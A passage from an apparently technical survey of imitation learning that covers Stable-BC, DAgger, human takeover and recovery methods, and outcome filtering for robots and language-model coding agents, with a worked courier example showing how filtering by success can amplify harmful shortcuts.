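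RISE mainly corrects for hard starts and lost coverage. It depends on the expert demonstrations being worth returning to and on the other recordings passing close enough to them for the policy to learn a way back. Huang and colleagues report cases where the two kinds of data did not overlap even after smoothing. Smoothing may also blur actions that need precision, so the engineer has to know which parts of a task can tolerate it. With play data, RISE's smallest gain over the clone of the expert data was on a threading task, where it succeeded 22.7% of the time, compared with 17.3% for the clone.

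### Pulling the policy back towards its data

An engineer can also leave the dataset unchanged and change how the clone behaves near the demonstrated states. *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) adds a term to the training loss that penalizes policies under which small deviations from the demonstrations grow.

Suppose a robot controls its velocity along a line and has drifted a small distance e from a demonstrated position. If the policy's velocity changes by k for each unit of distance, the drift changes at the rate

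de/dt = k × e

In one second, the drift grows by 65% if k is 0.5 per second and shrinks to 14% of its size if k is −2. When the state has several dimensions, a matrix replaces k, and the drift dies away if all the matrix's eigenvalues have negative real parts. Stable-BC penalizes positive real parts. This encourages the condition that Simchowitz and colleagues needed for small errors to stay small, but only near the demonstrated states.

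The calculation requires a model of how the robot moves. If the engineer also has a model of the environment, the penalty covers both the robot and the environment. Otherwise it covers only the robot's position and velocity, and a further penalty makes the policy less sensitive to changes in its surroundings. In that case, Mehta and colleagues have to assume that the environment stays within a fixed distance of what the demonstrations show. They also acknowledge that reducing this sensitivity can hurt performance, since a robot that ignores its surroundings may be stable but useless.

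In the main real-world test of Stable-BC, ten people each spent about two and a half minutes teaching a robot arm to play air hockey. Policies trained with Stable-BC made more successful hits in a row than ordinary clones when both had 15, 60 or 120 seconds of data. With 1,200 seconds from all ten people, the two methods performed about equally. In a driving simulation, Stable-BC also did better when the car started outside the region the demonstrations covered.

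Stable-BC therefore compensates for thin coverage around the demonstrated paths, and to some extent for unfamiliar starts nearby, but it does not correct for the selection of lucky outcomes. When a gripper closes without securing a cup, the arm may be exactly where it was in the demonstrations, with only the cup out of place. Drawing the arm towards familiar positions would not teach the policy to try again, and making the policy less sensitive to the cup could even make it more likely to continue without it. To learn to retry, the policy needs an example of a second attempt, either from the discarded recordings or from a person who demonstrates one.

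## Interactive correction: asking humans about the states the clone reaches

The unfamiliar states a clone will reach are hard to predict. In *interactive correction*, an engineer runs the clone to find them, asks a person what to do in them, and retrains on the answers. This can reveal states the clone reaches through bad luck as well as through its own mistakes.

### Labelling the states the policy visits

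The standard method is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. In its simplest form, it has five steps:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and the engineer clones a first policy from the demonstrations.
2. The engineer runs the policy and records the states it visits.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would take there.
4. The engineer adds the labelled states to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
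5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for N rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

In step 2, the policy's own actions decide where the episode goes. If the policy takes a bend too wide and ends up half off the road, that state enters the data, and the expert's label shows how to steer back. The first policies may make mistakes that later ones never would, so the engineer can let the expert control a share of the steps and reduce that share each round. Ross and colleagues report that the version without this sharing often works best.

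They prove that some policy in the sequence satisfies

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + u × T × ε_N + constant

J is the expected total cost and T the number of steps, as in the quadratic bound for ordinary cloning. ε_N is the lowest average loss that a single policy can achieve over the states visited in all N rounds. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert controls every later step.

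If the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only linearly with T. With T = 100, u = 5 and a loss of 0.0001 in both bounds, the middle term is 0.05, while the quadratic bound allows an extra cost of 1. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over the quadratic bound disappears. The losses in the two bounds may also differ, because ε_N covers the awkward states the policies reached as well as the expert's usual ones.

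The theorem also requires the loss to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction around a single minimum. A neural network's loss is generally not strongly convex as a function of its weights. The number of rounds must also grow roughly in proportion to u × T, even with unlimited episodes in each round. With only a few episodes per round, the number must grow with u²T², which is 250,000 in the example before counting constants.

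*Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (2018) reports a further limit on the guarantee, a proof by Cheng and Boots that DAgger does not always converge to a policy with low loss. The guarantee compares DAgger's policies with the single policy that does best on average across all the states they visited. If no policy does well on that average, matching the best one helps little.

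### Letting a person take over

Labelling in DAgger is awkward for people, because a driver has to turn the wheel of a car they aren't controlling. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that this can be unsafe, and that the apparent delay in the car's response probably makes the labels worse. *DART* (2017) also notes that the robot may have to enter dangerous states during training.

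In the variant by Kelly and colleagues, a person watches the policy and takes control when things go wrong. The engineer then trains the policy on the actions the person took while in control. In simulated and real driving, this method outperformed both DAgger and ordinary cloning.

The timing of a person's intervention affects which states enter the data. Someone who intervenes early records many small deviations and few serious ones, while someone who waits does the reverse. If the person doesn't notice a mistake, the data contain no correction for it. Once the person takes control, their actions determine the later states, which may therefore differ from those the policy would have reached.

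In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this effect with two-armed robots. They distinguish a recovery, which returns the robot to a familiar earlier state, from a correction, which completes the current part of the task from wherever the robot is. When operators chose for themselves, they mostly made corrections. In a simulated assembly task, their interventions contained three to ten times as many correction steps as recovery steps, and the share of recoveries fell in later rounds.

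Hu and colleagues therefore gave operators two rules. The first is to move the robot back to a familiar state before completing the current part of the task. The second is that the episode ends once that part is complete. A display shows operators where the grippers usually were in the original demonstrations. With these rules, the data contained at most about twice as many correction steps as recovery steps. For the same amount of data, ending the episode early also gave better policies than letting the robot carry on.

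Recoveries help because they allow another attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the policy gets back to a good position after a failed attempt with probability r, its overall chance of success is

p / (1 − r × (1 − p))

provided that it has unlimited time and the attempts are independent. When p is 50%, raising r from zero to 90% raises the overall success rate from 50% to 91%, with no improvement in the attempts themselves.

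*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) uses policy-calibrated noise to get more from each intervention. It adds artificial states around the ones a person corrected, with a spread that matches how the policy strays, and gives them actions that lead back to the person's path. This can turn one recovery into many similar ones, but not into a kind of recovery that nobody demonstrated.

### The humans do not answer as π+

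Filtering adds a difficulty that ordinary DAgger doesn't have. The filtered clone approximates π+, a policy that no person follows. When asked what to do in a state, a person answers according to π0, with the same mix of good and bad actions that the filter was meant to improve.

The following figures for the courier are original calculations. In 100 runs, π+ gets stuck about 12 times, whereas the kept trips from 100 human demonstrations contain about one stuck van. Running the policy is therefore a good way to find the state that the filter made rare. Suppose a driver takes over each time the van gets stuck, and the engineer replaces the policy's behaviour in that state with the drivers' behaviour, which is to wait for help 90% of the time. The policy still takes the pass on 57.7% of trips, but its on-time rate falls from 83.1% to 72.7%.

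If the drivers label every state, as in DAgger, they also label the fork, where they choose each road half the time. As these labels accumulate over many rounds, the policy returns to π0 and arrives on time on 71% of trips. This is consistent with the theorem, because the expert in its bound is whoever supplied the labels.

The engineer could filter the corrections by outcome too. Each takeover would have to continue until the van arrives or is late, because a label that nobody acts on has no outcome. Only corrections in which the driver cut the fence would pass, and the policy would return to 83.1% on time. But the filter would discard the corrections for nine in ten of the stuck vans that the engineer ran the policy to find. From 100 runs and about 12 takeovers, about one correction would remain, with a 31% chance of none. Takeovers would still save a lot of human time, because human demonstrators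 would have to drive about 100 complete trips to supply as many examples.

The next table applies if the policy chooses roads as π+ does and the engineer has enough corrections to learn from. In the last row, the driver telephones the farmer, who opens a gate in time in 80% of cases. This action is hypothetical, and no courier took it in the recordings.

| Corrections used when the van is stuck | On time | Trips with a cut fence |
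|---|---|---|
| All, from drivers who act as usual | 72.7% | 1.2% |
| Only those that ended on time | 83.1% | 11.5% |
| All, from drivers told to leave fences alone, who wait | 71.5% | 0% |
| All, from drivers told to leave fences alone, who telephone | 80.8% | 0% |

The ordinary answers bring fence-cutting back below the 1.4% that the 1/q limit allows, but on-time arrivals fall by about ten points. Filtering the corrections removes that protection. The last row shows that a person, unlike a filter, can think about the problem and add an action that is not in the recordings.

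### Whom to ask and which answers to keep

An engineer could ask only the best demonstrators for corrections. If one courier in ten always cuts the fence when stuck and the rest always wait, asking only the fence-cutters gives 83.1% on-time arrivals, and each of the 12 takeovers in 100 runs provides an example. If every courier cuts the fence one time in ten, choosing among them doesn't help. Choosing people avoids judging a correction by one lucky or unlucky result, as long as the engineer has seen enough of each person's trips to rank them. But a ranking based only on arrival times favours fence-cutters.

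Another possibility is to weight each correction by its advantage. A critic can estimate the advantage even for a label that nobody carried out, so the method works with DAgger as well as with takeovers. With exact values, the weighting would keep the fence-cutting and reject the waiting. But the critic has to learn these values from data, and 100 recorded trips would include only about one cut fence.

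Learned value functions may also rate recoveries too low. Hu and colleagues note that a recovery can undo progress on the current part of a task. Backing away from a shirt collar is the right move if it leads to a better second attempt, but a critic that mostly tracks progress may give it a negative advantage. The filter would then remove the behaviour the operator took over to demonstrate.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, mark all human corrections as good and estimate an advantage for each of the robot's remaining actions. They say this is reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, but acknowledge that taking over disrupts the robot's movement, that even experts vary in quality, and that corrections do little for subtler aspects of performance such as speed.

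### Trials on robots

Hu and colleagues tested their two rules on three real tasks: hanging a shirt, sealing a container and packing a takeaway box. They began with ordinary demonstrations and added six to ten rounds of takeovers. They kept the human segments and any episodes in which the robot completed the whole task without help, so part of their data came from filtering the policy's own episodes by outcome.

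With five hours of data, the robot hung the shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. Hu and colleagues compare this with an earlier system that reached 75% after about 89 hours of demonstrations. The 95% confidence interval for the new result is about 66% to 87%, so the success rates may well be equal, but the new system used far less data. The robots and task details also differed. In a more reliable comparison on the same robot, the new method needed at most half as much data as ordinary demonstrations to reach the same performance. It also consistently outperformed takeovers without the two rules.

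Amin and colleagues, at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, combined takeovers with outcome labels. Their policy is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. After each batch of episodes, people label each one as a success or a failure. A second network learns from these labels to predict how many steps remain until success, and the change in its prediction estimates each action's advantage. The policy then trains on all the episodes, including the failures, with an extra input that marks each action as good or bad. When the robot runs, that input is always set to "good".

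For cardboard box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 unaided episodes and 360 with human interventions. After the second round, the robot completed about twice as many boxes per hour as before. Adding data from the robot's own runs also more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate for making espresso and folding varied laundry. These comparisons combine corrected and unaided episodes, so they don't show how much the corrections contributed.

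*Advantage-weighted regression* gives poor actions less weight or discards them, so it is close to filtered cloning. A policy trained this way on the same data for folding T-shirts and shorts achieved a reasonable success rate, but worked much more slowly than the policy that learned from both good and bad actions, labeled as such.

Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) had less encouraging results with corrections in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*. Their system came ninth in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which a simulated robot does household chores. The organizers supplied 200 human demonstrations of each task, which contained almost no recoveries, and a single failed grasp ended many of the robot's episodes.

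The team saved the simulator's full state during runs, so they could restart it close to a failure. They tried two kinds of recovery data:

- *Scripted recoveries.* Coding agents wrote sequences of movements, such as approach, grasp and release, for particular failures. On a task that involved turning on a radio, training on these recoveries raised the success rate of a specialized policy from about 50% to 60–75%. On hanging pictures, it fixed the targeted failure but not the whole task.
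- *Human recoveries.* People took control from the failure states by remote control. For setting up a coffee station, the team trained one policy on the 200 demonstrations and another on the same demonstrations plus 70 human recoveries, about nine minutes of data in all. The average score, which gives partial credit for each completed goal, was 0.267 without the recoveries and 0.367 with them. If the recoveries made no difference, chance would produce a gain at least this large about 13% of the time.

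Larchenko and colleagues left both kinds of recovery data out of their final system. The main policy closed most of the gap with longer training on the ordinary demonstrations, and they suspect that recovery data mainly help policies that have not trained enough. This fits the earlier calculation that learning to recover adds little when a policy seldom fails. But their final policy averaged only 0.392 over all 100 tasks, so it still failed often. They lacked the time and computing power to test recoveries across all the tasks.

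They also found a possible substitute for the human. They turned failures into short recovery tasks, each with a goal the simulator could check, and gave some to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026. It solved every task they gave it, but they did not train their policy on its solutions.

### Expert corrections for language-model agents

Corrections are easier to collect when the expert is another program. Developers often train a small language model, the student, to imitate a stronger one on tasks such as fixing software bugs. The student may search the wrong file early on and end up with a history unlike any in the expert's runs.

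Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, let the student start each task and switched to the expert at a random turn between 0 and 30. In one run, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found and fixed it. Random switching avoids the bias of an observer who decides when to step in. The expert works until the end of the run, so Lauffer and colleagues could keep only the runs whose final code passed all its tests. They trained the student only on the expert's turns.

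On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects, the reported relative gains over imitating complete expert runs were 14% for a student with 7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 32 billion. The larger student fixed 40.0% of the bugs. A comparable model trained on complete expert runs fixed 36.4% in the study's own evaluation, but that model's developers had reported 40.2%, so the size of the gain depends on which figure is right.

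As with human demonstrations, the test filter keeps corrections in proportion to the expert's chance of success after the switch, so it selects among the student's mistakes. If the expert can rescue 60% of runs with a minor mistake but only 10% of runs with a serious one, the filter reduces the ratio of serious to minor mistakes by a factor of six. Lan and colleagues, cited in *LLM4Cov* (2026), found that discarding failed runs gave too much weight to easy cases, and that adding parts of the failures back improved the trained agents.

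Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original method. At each turn of a run, either the student or the expert is chosen at random to act, and the expert is chosen less often over time. The expert labels every turn, whoever acts, and the student trains on those labels with no outcome filter.

The smaller student, with 4 billion parameters, fixed 27.3% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and the larger, with 8 billion, fixed 29.8%, which were 3.9 and 3.6 points above the best competing method. The competing methods included filtered cloning, which trained on complete expert runs that passed their tests, so DAgger beat it by at least those margins. On a separate set of 100 tasks, DAgger beat the best competitor by only one task with the smaller student and three with the larger.

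These experiments support collecting data in the student's own states, but they provide little evidence about asking people to label those states. The expert programs could label thousands of states without fatigue or delay, and the developers could choose an expert much stronger than the student. A robotics team that wants better labels than π0 can provide may have no such program.

### Filtering the clone's own episodes

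An engineer can also run the clone, keep its successful episodes and train on those, without asking anyone for corrections. This refreshes the states in the data, since the clone meets the mountain's real risks each time it drives. These are the exact results for the courier if each policy trains only on the successes of the one before:

| Policy | Takes the pass | On time | Trips with a cut fence |
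|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50% | 71% | 1% |
| After one round (π+) | 57.7% | 83.1% | 11.5% |
| After two rounds | 69.5% | 87.8% | 13.9% |
| After three rounds | 79.2% | 91.7% | 15.8% |
| In the limit | 100% | 100% | 20% |

By the second round, the mismatch in the stuck state is gone. Since π+ always gets out of that state, the filter keeps every trip on which its van gets stuck. These make up 13.9% of the kept trips, and the policy trained on the kept trips gets stuck on exactly 13.9% of its own.

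Filtering the clone's own trips teaches recovery only if the clone sometimes recovers. Suppose the first clone saw no demonstrations of cutting a fence and always waits when its van is stuck. The filter deletes every trip in which the van gets stuck, so the next clone doesn't learn to escape either. Further rounds still teach the clones to prefer the pass, but they can't arrive on time on more than 80% of trips. A human who took over once could demonstrate the missing action, and later rounds could then make it more common.

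The experiments give mixed results. Amin and colleagues ran two versions of the shirt-folding task without human corrections, again training on failures as well as successes. On the ordinary version, two rounds of 300 episodes raised completed folds per hour by 50%. On a stricter version, in which the collar had to face upwards, two rounds of 600 episodes produced a policy that succeeded 97% of the time from a position where the starting policy had often failed. Lauffer and colleagues, by contrast, found that training a language model on its own successful runs could make it much worse. Some of those runs contained long loops in which the model reread the same files before fixing the bug, and training reinforced the loops.

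Each further round of filtering also multiplies the limit on harm by another 1/q. Even in a deterministic task with a single start, where the limit holds, keeping the top 10% allows harm at up to 10 times the human rate after one round and 1,000 times after three. No person chooses any of the new actions, so the outcome test alone determines which behaviour becomes more common.

People can still influence the result through that test. Amin and colleagues had human raters judge each evaluation episode on several aspects of quality. If a rater inspected the courier's route and failed every trip with a cut fence, the filter would remove fence-cutting in the first round, and repeated rounds would approach 80% on time with every fence intact.
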